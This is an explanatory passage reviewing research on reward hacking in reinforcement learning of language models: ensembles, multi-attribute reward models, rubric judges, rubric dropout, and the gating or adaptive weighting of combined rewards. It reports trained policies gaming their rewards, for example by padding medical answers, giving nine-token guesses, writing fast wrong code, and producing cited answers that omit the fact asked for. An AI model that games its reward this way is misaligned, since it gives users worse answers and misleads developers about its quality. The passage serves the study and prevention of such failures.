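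### Why adding models stops helping

Later work was less encouraging. According to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2024 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Simple arithmetic shows why we should expect this.

Suppose each model's score equals true quality plus an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average of $k$ errors contains $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances:

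$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[k\sigma^2+k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2\right]=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Only the second term shrinks as the ensemble grows. The share of the original error variance that survives averaging is:

| Correlation of errors | 5 models | 20 models | Any number of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | approaches 0% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 52.5% | never below 50% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 90.5% | never below 90% |

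In the earlier case, the variance of a single model's errors is a quarter of the variance of quality, so 80% of each rise in the proxy reward is real. Five models with independent errors raise that share to 95%. If their errors correlate at 0.5, five models raise it to 87%, and even with a thousand models it would stay below 89%.

Reward models can make the same errors for many reasons. In the experiments of Coste and colleagues, all five members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained network and were trained on the same labels, including the same flipped ones. If labellers favour long answers, every model trained on their choices will probably score long answers higher too. The formula covers only the average, but the two cautious methods also fail on shared errors because they work by detecting disagreement between models.

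Training each model on a different part of the data could lower $\rho$. Coste and colleagues chose not to do this because reward models trained on less data perform worse, and the lower correlation would have come with a larger $\sigma^2$ for every member.

An ensemble therefore works well against errors that arise by chance in training, such as one model overrating a strange kind of response. It does not remove or reveal any bias in the labels or the pretrained network.

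### Scoring different attributes

Developers can also score responses on several different criteria instead of scoring them several times on the same one. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model that rates each response on 19 criteria, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. It uses ratings partly because comparisons discard information, since a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

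The researchers froze an 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry reward model and fitted a layer on top to predict attribute ratings from eight datasets. They then trained a small network, the gate, on ordinary comparisons. The gate uses the prompt to give each attribute a weight, so safety can count for a lot when a prompt could easily lead to an unsafe answer and for very little in a question about algebra. The weights are non-negative and add up to one.

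Most of the 19 ratings turned out to be strongly correlated with verbosity. A weighted sum would inherit this bias whatever the weights, so the researchers corrected each rating first:

$$r_i'=r_i-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

The researchers chose each $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected rating had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. This removes a bias that nearly all the scores share, which an ensemble can't do, but only because the researchers suspected the bias and had a separate measure of it. The correction is also tuned to the reference dataset, and a policy in training may produce responses unlike those in it.

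On RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, ArmoRM scored 89.0, while a Bradley–Terry model of the same size scored 83.6. ArmoRM did much better on difficult chat comparisons (76.8 against 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 against 86.4), and slightly worse on ordinary chat (96.9 against 99.4). It was also trained on additional data, so the overall improvement can't be attributed to its structure alone. These experiments didn't involve training a policy, and a good score on fixed comparisons is weak evidence about over-optimisation.

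### Training overall preference and attributes together

Policy experiments come from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. Their reward model has one shared network and two output layers, or heads. One head produces an overall score and learns from comparisons. The other produces a rating for each attribute and learns from rated responses. If $f(x,y)$ is the shared network's representation of a response, training minimises

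$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(w_S^\top(f(x,y_w)-f(x,y_l))\big)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left\|w_M^\top f(x,y)-a\right\|^2$$

where $w_S$ and $w_M$ are the weights of the two heads and $a$ is the list of human or AI ratings. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss and the second is the squared error of the predicted ratings. Both terms shape $f$, so the overall score can benefit from the ratings even if the developer discards the attribute head after training.

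Zhang and colleagues tested the jointly trained model in a difficult setting, where the optimisation prompts came from a different distribution from the reward model's training data. The policy and reward models had 2 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. Gold reward fell with two earlier methods. It fell under best-of-n with GRM, which regularises the reward model with a text-generation task, and under PPO with ODIN, which gives length a separate reward. The jointly trained model beat every alternative under both best-of-n and PPO, and its overall score alone worked about as well as the average of its two heads.

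The range of optimisation was modest, with best-of-n going up to $n=405$, a KL divergence of about 5, compared with 8.4 in Coste and colleagues' experiments. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model showed no clear reward hacking either, although the jointly trained one still reached a higher gold reward.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a comparison model and an attribute model separately and added their scores. Under PPO the pair did better than the two earlier methods, but under best-of-n it did worse than the comparison model alone. They blame the weak attribute model. The main practical problem is that careful human ratings of separate attributes are hard to collect in quantity, and ratings from language models are often of lower quality. Adding a reward trained on scarce labels can therefore make the combined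 score less accurate.

Joint training seems to reduce reward-model overfitting, though the evidence is indirect. With 400,000 comparisons, the joint model scored 72.8 overall on RewardBench, against 68.2 for a Bradley–Terry model. With 40,000, it scored 71.0 against 64.2, so its advantage was larger with less data, where overfitting is a greater risk. An ensemble of three models scored 71.0 and 65.2 respectively. The attribute head's score also rose, from 66.0 to 79.9 in one configuration. But the joint model was trained on ratings that the other models did not use, and the two data sizes used different sets of ratings. A direct test would compare accuracy on training data with accuracy on new data, with and without the second head.

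Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a high overall score guarantees a minimum average rating across the attributes. One assumption is that the ratings, taken together, rise with overall preference. This is reasonable for correctness and coherence, but less safe for goals that can conflict, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Even if the assumptions hold, the rating on any one attribute can still be low, because the guarantee covers only the average.

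### One preference model per principle

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) used comparisons from GPT-3.5-Turbo to train a separate preference model for each of about a dozen principles, including factuality, toxicity, sycophancy and conciseness. PPO then trained a policy on a combination of the scores. Williams notes that a weighted sum has no theoretical advantage over a single reward, because a single reward can always be defined to equal the sum. Any benefit has to come from the separate parts being easier to learn.

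Preference models for individual principles were generally more accurate on those principles than a single model was on overall preference. Combined, they also predicted human choices better. A combined score from the 2019 model GPT-2-medium was slightly more accurate than a single score from Llama-2-7B, a model about twenty times larger.

Human raters much more often preferred the Llama-2-7B policy trained on separate principles to one trained on a single score. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, the advantage shrank as policy size increased, so it may be smaller still for current models.

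Williams tried seven ways of combining the scores besides equal weighting, including the worst-case and uncertainty-penalised formulas that Coste and colleagues used for ensembles. The differences between them were indistinguishable from noise, at least for GPT-2-medium. This is surprising because a low score on one principle doesn't necessarily mean that a model has made an error. The experiments compared finished policies and didn't track a gold reward as optimisation increased, so they show that separate principles can produce a better policy, but not that they delay the peak in gold reward.

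Separate scores can still expose a bias in preference data. When Williams fitted weights to a dataset of human preferences, avoiding sycophancy was the only principle with a negative weight, which indicates that people had tended to choose the more sycophantic answer. A single reward model would learn that tendency without the developer seeing it. With a separate score, the developer can set the weight to zero or above and accept slightly lower accuracy on the flawed data. Other biases remain hidden, though. GPT-3.5-Turbo made all the comparisons, so any general bias it has, such as towards a confident tone, could affect the scores for every principle.

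### Rubrics: errors by the judge

Rubrics take decomposition furthest, often with separate criteria for each prompt. The reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the judge model marks as met:

$$R=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad s_i\in\{0,1\}$$

A list of criteria is far more detailed than one learned score, and developers can read it line by line. It can fail if the judge applies a criterion wrongly or the list leaves something out.

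Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three frontier models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, graded the same responses but had no influence on training. The panel and the judge used the same rubrics, so any gap between their scores came from the judging.

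At each checkpoint, the researchers calculated what share of the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met were rejected by the whole panel. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so a growing proportion of the policy's apparent gains were undeserved. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

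Results were similar on HealthBench, an outside test that grades medical answers by physicians' criteria. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

The stronger judge therefore reduced this kind of failure substantially but did not eliminate it. Combining several judges might reduce it less, because both judges made the same sorts of mistake in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or counted a related topic as the exact claim. This doesn't give a value for $\rho$, since mistakes of the same sort needn't fall on the same answers, but it is a reason to expect a high one. Both judges also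 came from OpenAI, and the mistakes of models from different companies might be less alike.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to tell when to stop training without using a panel. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write those answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric without being shown it. Within each run, the difference tracked the panel's reward closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and it reached its best value within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The weak judge's reward kept rising almost to the end, so it could not be used to decide when to stop.

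### Rubrics: gaps in the list

Even training with an accurate judge didn't make the policy better overall. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge with those from the untrained policy. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% without it.

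On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Their overall quality fell by 1.02 points. This is unlikely to be just a matter of taste, because language models acting as judges tend to favour longer answers, yet here they preferred the shorter ones.

Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation is that it is far easier for a rubric to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it might go wrong. In their rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% to criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of presence criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. These are correlations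 from one run per setting, and the researchers didn't test whether rebalancing the weights would fix the problem.

### Easy points for a missed decision

The way a rubric adds up its criteria also causes problems, even when no criteria are missing. Suppose a medical rubric has thirty equally weighted criteria, one of which is sending the patient to hospital. An answer that does this and meets nine other criteria scores 10 out of 30, while an answer that doesn't but meets fifteen criteria for minor advice scores 15. A reminder to drink plenty of water adds as much to the score as the decision that might save the patient, and is much easier for the model to learn.

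*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested for this incentive before any training by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the rubric reward changed. Mentioning one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

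They then trained 4-billion-parameter policies and measured their coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed rubrics like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria, which were not used in training, for whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient and states it clearly. Each trained policy's result is the average of three runs.

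| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall judgement | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained policy answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. Neither halving the response limit nor changing the weights helped much. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the policy from learning.

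Grouping the criteria did help. In the grouped versions, related criteria earn credit only if the answer meets all of them. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, which the policy meets independently with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. If the reward were a sum, a small increase in any of these probabilities would raise the expected reward by the same amount. With grouping, the gain is proportional to the product of the other two probabilities, which is 0.81 for the hard criterion and 0.09 for each easy one, so the policy gains nine times as much from improving on the hard one. The rewritten version also gives each group a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the answer does something such as delaying urgent care.

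Surprisingly, one overall judgement of the whole list did as well as the carefully rewritten groups. This counts against the idea that compression is the main problem, since this reward gives the policy no separate credit for any criterion. It seems to work because the judge still reads all the detail and considers the criteria together. However, when all the criteria were merged into a single all-or-nothing group, about two thirds of the sampled sets of answers received identical rewards, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from those sets.

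Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and the best version recovered less than two fifths. This experiment doesn't refute Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, because the sum across groups still rewards extra material and the criteria may still omit things that matter. The weighted sum reduced appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points and rewriting them recovered 7.5. A language model produced all these scores by applying the criteria, and no clinicians took part in the grading.

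### Hiding some of the criteria

Another approach, which takes less compute, is to keep changing which criteria count. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step. All the responses to a prompt were scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO could still compare them. On average, this leaves the direction of the update unchanged, but it adds noise, especially to responses whose advantage depends on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than an established mechanism, that this noise should make tricks that exploit a single criterion harder to learn.

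They trained policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the gold judge. For the largest policy, the gold scores on two benchmarks were as follows, with the late score averaged over steps 400 to 600:

| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
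| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the best score reached in training and mostly helped by slowing the decline afterwards. In science, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. Dropout would therefore add little for a developer who can afford a gold judge and stops at the peak, but it would reduce the loss in score for one who can't and trains too long. Removing 60% of the criteria was too much in the medical runs, where the late score was half a point lower than without dropout. Each condition had only one run, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

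Correlation is as much of an obstacle here as it is in ensembles. If three criteria reward nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time, and otherwise the same trick still raises the reward. Yang and colleagues therefore tried removing similar criteria together, which improved the gold score further in both subjects and at every policy size. Reweighting the rubric towards the criteria that best distinguish the current responses lowered the gold score, which was 27.0 in medicine late in training. This may have concentrated training on the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

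Grouping and dropout both work with criteria that someone has already written. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing criteria before training by having a language model write bad answers that still earn full marks. For example, an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia gets full marks from a rubric that checks only the capital's name. Once a second model confirms the defect, a third revises the rubric to catch it. This process runs for up to seven rounds.

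The revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in a single attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Policies trained on them did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The procedure can repair only defects that the attacking model finds and the confirming model confirms. In the main tests, the same language model did the attacking, confirming and repairing, so the rubrics may still have defects that this model misses.

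## Can adding a valid reward make the result worse?

Adding a valid reward can make the result worse, at least in experiments. Most of the failures described so far came from a flawed score, but training can also go wrong when every reward accurately measures something the developer wants. For example, a policy trained on the sum of two accurate checks, one for correct answers and one for short answers, can end up giving short, wrong answers. Researchers call this aggregation-induced reward hacking because it results from how the developer combines the rewards.

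A maths assistant might earn one point for a correct answer, one for the right format and one for staying within a length limit. A correct answer that is badly formatted and too long scores 1, and so does a wrong answer that has the right format but is too long. The training algorithm uses only the total, so it reinforces both equally. Format and length are much easier to learn than mathematics, so the assistant learns them first. Most of its responses may then meet both requirements but have the wrong answer. If none of the responses to a prompt is correct, GRPO has no correct answer to reinforce.

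Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 maths problems with these three rewards, equally weighted. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, so the format and length rewards together must have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. The responses also became much shorter, although the length reward gave full marks to anything up to 2,800 tokens (words or word fragments).

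The sum ranked individual responses sensibly here, since a correct answer that met both other conditions scored 3 and a wrong one scored 2. But training settled on the responses that scored 2. In other cases, a sum can rank whole policies wrongly, so even perfect optimisation would give a bad result.

### A model with two rewards

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analysed a case of this kind mathematically. Their model has a primary reward, such as correctness, and a secondary one, such as brevity, each worth 0 or 1. The policy chooses between three kinds of response to a single prompt:

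- A useless response earns neither reward.
- A quick answer always earns the brevity reward, and is also correct with probability $\eta$.
- A careful answer earns both rewards with probability $\eta$. Otherwise it is long, and correct with probability $\rho$.

With $\eta=0.1$ and $\rho=0.9$, the averages are:

| | Correct | Brief | Sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer | 10% | 100% | 1.10 |
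| Careful answer | 91% | 10% | 1.01 |

The quick answer scores higher on average because it always gets at least one point, while the careful answer sometimes gets none. The expected difference is $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$, which is positive whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1.

The paper's first theorem applies to any rule that treats the two rewards interchangeably, scores an answer higher for earning one than for earning neither, and scores it at least as high for earning both as for earning one. Under any such rule, GRPO eventually produces only quick answers, whatever the policy did at the start. In one calculation, the policy began with 45% careful answers and 5% quick ones. The careful answers became more common at first, but the quick ones then replaced them. Real quality therefore rose and then fell, much as it does in over-optimisation, even though neither reward contained an error.

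Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the developer wants. If correctness is worth 0.9 and brevity 0.1, a quick answer is worth 0.19 on average and a careful one 0.83, so training on the sum has produced a much worse policy. If the developer valued the two equally, quick answers would be the right result. In general, the outcome is hacking when $\rho$ times the true value of correctness exceeds the true value of brevity. The theorem therefore describes a weighting mistake that is easy to make because equal weights look neutral.

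The theorem relies on restrictive assumptions. There is one prompt and a fixed set of responses, the policy follows the average update rather than a random sample, and there is no KL penalty. The quick answer is also assumed to earn its reward every time, which gives it the advantage that drives the result. The theorem doesn't establish how quickly quick answers take over. With $\eta=0.8$, $\rho=0.5$ and a start of 1% quick answers, this took about a million updates. The proof does not extend to separate normalisation. In Li and colleagues' calculations with $\rho=0.9$, training with that method also ended in quick answers when $\eta$ was below about 0.18, but above that the result depended on the starting policy.

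### Correct answers against short ones

Li and colleagues then trained real models on hard maths problems for 500 steps. The primary reward was for a correct final answer. The secondary reward was for a response of fewer than 200 tokens in one set of runs, and for a negative final answer in another. The negative-answer reward is deliberately flawed, since only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. Only the brevity runs are therefore directly relevant to whether a valid reward can do harm.

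The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four attempts at a problem is correct.

| Training reward | Brevity runs: pass@4 | Brevity runs: mean length (tokens) | Negative-answer runs: pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| Weighted sum, 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
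| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian constraint | 0.222 | 9 | 0.040 |
| Separate normalisation | 0.217 | 9 | 0.021 |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

Adding the brevity reward to the correctness reward cut pass@4 by almost two thirds, because the policy stopped working through problems and guessed. In the same experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the policy trained on the sum of the two rewards was asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21. It gave only the answer 1, with no working, when the correct answer is 4.

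Longer training on the equally weighted sum would probably not have helped, because the guessing policy scored higher on that sum than the gated policy did. On single attempts, the guessing policy was correct 20.7% of the time and brief every time, for an average total of 1.207. The gated policy was correct 43.8% of the time and brief 70.5% of the time, for an average total of 1.143.

The other methods failed for different reasons. Taking the minimum of the two rewards gives credit only to answers that are both correct and short, so a correct answer with 200 tokens of working gets no more credit than a wrong one. Separate normalisation puts the two rewards on the same scale but does not make correctness count for more than brevity.

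In the Lagrangian run, the target was for at least half the responses to be short, and the weight on brevity fell whenever the policy exceeded that target. Once it did, the weight reached zero within about 20 steps and training continued on correctness alone, but the policy still finished with nine-token answers. Removing a harmful reward may therefore not undo the damage once correct, worked-out answers have become too rare to reinforce. This was only one version of constrained training, and other versions set their limits differently.

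Two methods from earlier research on over-optimisation did not help with the brevity reward either. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 left the collapse unchanged, and a coefficient of 1 kept the policy from learning much. With rubric dropout, which here ignored the secondary reward for a random half of the groups, the policy still ended up guessing. Rubric dropout protected Qwen3-4B from the negative-answer reward, but not the smaller model.

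The results were similar in programming, where the primary reward was for passing all the tests and the secondary one was for running in under 60 milliseconds. For Qwen3-4B, pass@4 was 0.593 with the correctness reward alone, 0.350 with the sum of the two rewards and 0.595 with the gate. The policy trained on the sum wrote fast programs that gave wrong answers.

A brevity reward did less harm in some other models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to reason within the 128-token limit, so its single-attempt accuracy was still between 0.55 and 0.62 with the sum, compared with 0.766 with correctness alone. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 512-token limit, accuracy was 0.708 with correctness alone and 0.579 with the sum, though the latter swung widely during training. With the flawed negative-answer reward, the Qwen model's accuracy matched that of correctness-only training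 for most of the run, then collapsed to 0.044.

All the secondary rewards in these experiments are simple synthetic rules with a sharp cut-off, which makes them unusually easy to satisfy without doing the task. A learned score for clarity or tone would be harder to maximise with a nine-token guess. The paper is also an October 2026 preprint that mostly reports one run per setting. The sum was accidentally tested twice, because one of the alternative formulas turned out to be mathematically equivalent to it for rewards of 0 and 1, and both runs collapsed in the same way.

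### Why a small weight may not help

The obvious remedy is to give brevity less weight. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and this can cancel the weight. Suppose a group of eight responses contains no correct answer and one brief one, and brevity has weight $w$. The rewards are one $w$ and seven zeros. Their mean is $w/8$ and their standard deviation is $w\sqrt7/8$, so the brief answer's advantage is

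$$\frac{w-w/8}{w\sqrt7/8}=\sqrt7\approx2.65$$

The weight has disappeared. Whether brevity counts for 1 or 0.1, the policy gets the same push towards the brief, wrong answer, and 2.65 is the largest advantage possible in a group of eight. (This uses the standard deviation that divides by eight. The sample version, which divides by seven, gives 2.47, again for any weight.)

A small weight does work in groups that also contain a correct answer:

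| Group of eight | Response | Advantage with brevity weight 1 | Advantage with brevity weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correct answer, one brief answer | Brief and wrong | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| One long correct answer, one brief wrong answer | Long and correct | 1.73 | 2.63 |
| One long correct answer, one brief wrong answer | Brief and wrong | 1.73 | −0.11 |

The danger therefore lies in hard problems. Before training, Qwen3-4B got only about 5% of attempts right. If every problem were equally hard, about two thirds of groups of eight would contain no correct answer, and the proportion is higher when difficulty varies. Brief answers are also rare at first, but when one appears in a group with no correct answer, training reinforces it at full strength.

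Li and colleagues calculated how small the added reward's weight must be to be safe in their two-reward model when no response can earn both rewards. If careful answers are correct 90% of the time, any weight below that of correctness is safe. If they are correct 30% of the time and the policy already tends to give quick answers, even a weight of one thousandth is too large. Real training data mixes easy and hard prompts, so no single weight is safe for all of them.

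A developer might find a reward weight that works, but can't assume it will work for another model or another reward. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the negative-answer reward, every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led to collapse, and smaller weights only delayed it. For Qwen3-4B, a weight of 0.1 was safe with the negative-answer reward but useless with the brevity reward.

A simpler option might be to use Dr. GRPO with a small weight on brevity. This variant of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the weight keeps its intended effect. In the two-reward model, training then favours careful answers whenever the weight on brevity, relative to correctness, is below $\rho$. Li and colleagues trained models with Dr. GRPO only on equal weights, which failed, so these runs don't show whether a small weight would have worked.

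### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

The method that worked best in these experiments was a gate. With a primary reward $R_P$ and a secondary reward $R_A$, the combined reward is

$$R=R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\lambda=1$, a wrong answer earns 0 whether or not it is brief, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct answer earns 1. Unlike the minimum, the gate still pays for correct answers that miss the secondary goal. In a group with no correct answer, all the rewards are zero and the policy doesn't change, which removes the problem with small weights. Liu and colleagues tested a similar condition in *GDPO*.

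Li and colleagues prove that in their two-reward model the gate always leads to careful answers eventually, provided that careful answers are sometimes correct. In training, the gate kept most of the accuracy and made responses shorter. For Qwen3-4B, 33.2% of responses were both correct and short, compared with 11.8% for training on correctness alone and 20.7% for training on the sum. The size of the bonus had little effect on accuracy, which stayed between 0.254 and 0.282 on the smaller model as $\lambda$ varied from 0.25 to 4.

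The gate still reduces accuracy. The smaller model's accuracy was 0.310 without any brevity reward. In the Llama models, the gate reduced single-attempt accuracy from 0.766 to 0.657 and 0.627, so for the 8-billion-parameter version the gate was barely better than the sum.

Part of the harm may come from behaviour learned on some prompts carrying over to others. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, gating increased the share of responses that were short and wrong from about 7% to 39%, even though those responses received no reward. The policy probably learned to be brief on problems it could solve and then became brief on the rest. The theorem can't account for this because it covers only one prompt at a time.

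A gate also works only if the policy succeeds often enough on the primary reward. If it almost never answers correctly, almost every reward is zero and the policy has little to learn from.

Someone also has to choose the primary reward. Li and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require knowing what each reward means. They train a separate policy on each reward alone for 300 steps, measure each policy's per-token KL divergence from the starting policy, and choose the reward that produced the lowest divergence. They reason that a reward with an easy shortcut will quickly move the policy towards responses it almost never gave before. For Qwen3-4B, the divergence was 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness. Correctness had the lowest divergence in all eight combinations of model and task they report in detail.

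How far a reward moves the policy is a useful warning sign, but a poor basis for choosing a goal. A reward that gave every response the same score would not move the policy at all, so it would do best on this test but teach the model nothing. The researchers caution that a small movement does not guarantee agreement with what people want. In all their experiments, any developer would have known in advance that correctness should come first.

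Choosing the primary reward is harder for the assistant with the tax question. If safety is primary, recommending tax evasion earns nothing, a harmless but useless suggestion earns half the reward, and safe, useful advice earns all of it. If helpfulness is primary, recommending tax evasion can earn half the reward. Because the gate enforces a ranking, it doesn't let a developer trade a little safety for a lot of helpfulness. Li and colleagues leave cases with several primary goals, or none that deserves priority, to future work.

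### Adjusting the weights during training

Yuan and colleagues avoid fixing a ranking and instead change the weights as training proceeds. Their method raises the weight of a reward that is low compared with the others, varies a lot between responses, or has stopped improving. For reward $i$, it multiplies three factors:

$$U_i=\underbrace{\text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu-\mu_i)\big)}_{\text{shortfall}}\times\underbrace{\left(1+\lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i+\epsilon}\right)}_{\text{volatility}}\times\underbrace{\text{softplus}(-k_p\Delta_i)}_{\text{lack of progress}}$$

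Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are running estimates of the reward's mean and standard deviation, $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means, $\Delta_i$ is the latest change in the mean, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The function $\text{softplus}(z)=\log(1+e^z)$ keeps the factors positive. The constants $k_s$, $k_p$ and $\lambda$ control how strongly each factor responds. The method then rescales the weights to average 1.

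Suppose every reward is 0 or 1, accuracy averages 0.3, format and length each average 0.9, and these averages are not changing. With the constants from the maths experiments ($k_s=k_p=5$ and $\lambda=1$), the weight is about 2.6 for accuracy and 0.2 for each of the others. A wrong answer with the right format and length would earn 0.4, while a correct answer that missed both would earn 2.6. If each reward had a weight of 1, the two answers would earn 2 and 1.

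The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B across three sets of maths problems, MATH-500, AMC and AIME:

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| GRPO, double weight on accuracy | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| GRPO, more weight on recently improving rewards | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 |
| GRPO, adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
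| GDPO (separate normalisation), equal weights | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| PPO, equal weights | 54.3 | 53.5 | 55.8 |

Adaptive weights raised accuracy by 23 points compared with equal weights, but by only about 5 points compared with the untrained model, because training with equal weights had lowered accuracy. Adaptive weights also reduced format and length scores by about 25 points each relative to equal weights. The loss was largest on AIME, the hardest problems, where accuracy rose from 6.8 to 32.0 while format compliance fell from 93.4 to 42.7. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need longer working, so more responses hit the 3,000-token limit before closing the required tags.

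This is probably an improvement for a person reading the answers, but it might not be for a program that can read only correctly formatted ones. The loss of formatting doesn't always occur. For DeepSeekMath-7B, an older 7-billion-parameter model, adaptive weights increased accuracy from 15.9 to 18.6 with almost no change in format.

With equal weights, the training algorithm also had a large effect on accuracy. GDPO's policy was 15 points more accurate than GRPO's, although their totals on these tests were almost the same (2.25 and 2.26, counting each score out of 1). An equally weighted sum isn't always harmful under GRPO, since DeepSeek-R1's developers successfully used one for correctness and format.

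A similar failure occurred without any length reward in training to answer questions from retrieved documents. One reward was for correct content and the other for citations that supported the text. With equal weights, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's correctness score on one dataset fell from 21.7 before training to 14.8, while its citation score rose from 38.9 to 71.7. In one example, the documents contained the answer, "Rob Davies", but the response gave a well-cited description of the Department of Trade and Industry and never named him. Replacing equal weights with adaptive ones raised the model's average correctness score over two datasets from 37.4 to 65.7 and its average citation score from 81.0 to 85.4.

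The benefit of adaptive weights almost disappeared when the rewards were ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The average rose only from 78.9 to 79.5 for Qwen3-4B and from 81.0 to 81.6 for the Llama model. These scores tend to rise and fall together, so a policy gains little by pursuing one at the expense of the others. Because ArmoRM both trained and graded the policies, the figures are weak evidence of real quality.

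Yuan and colleagues did not train a policy on accuracy alone, so we can't tell from their maths experiment how much of the damage came from adding the other two rewards. The main results come from single runs, and the AIME set contains only 30 different problems. The method scored 32.0 there, against 17.9 for the best competing method, a difference of about four problems. Varying the constants gave average accuracies between 54.5 and 60.7, and the headline result comes from the default settings, which were the best of those tried.

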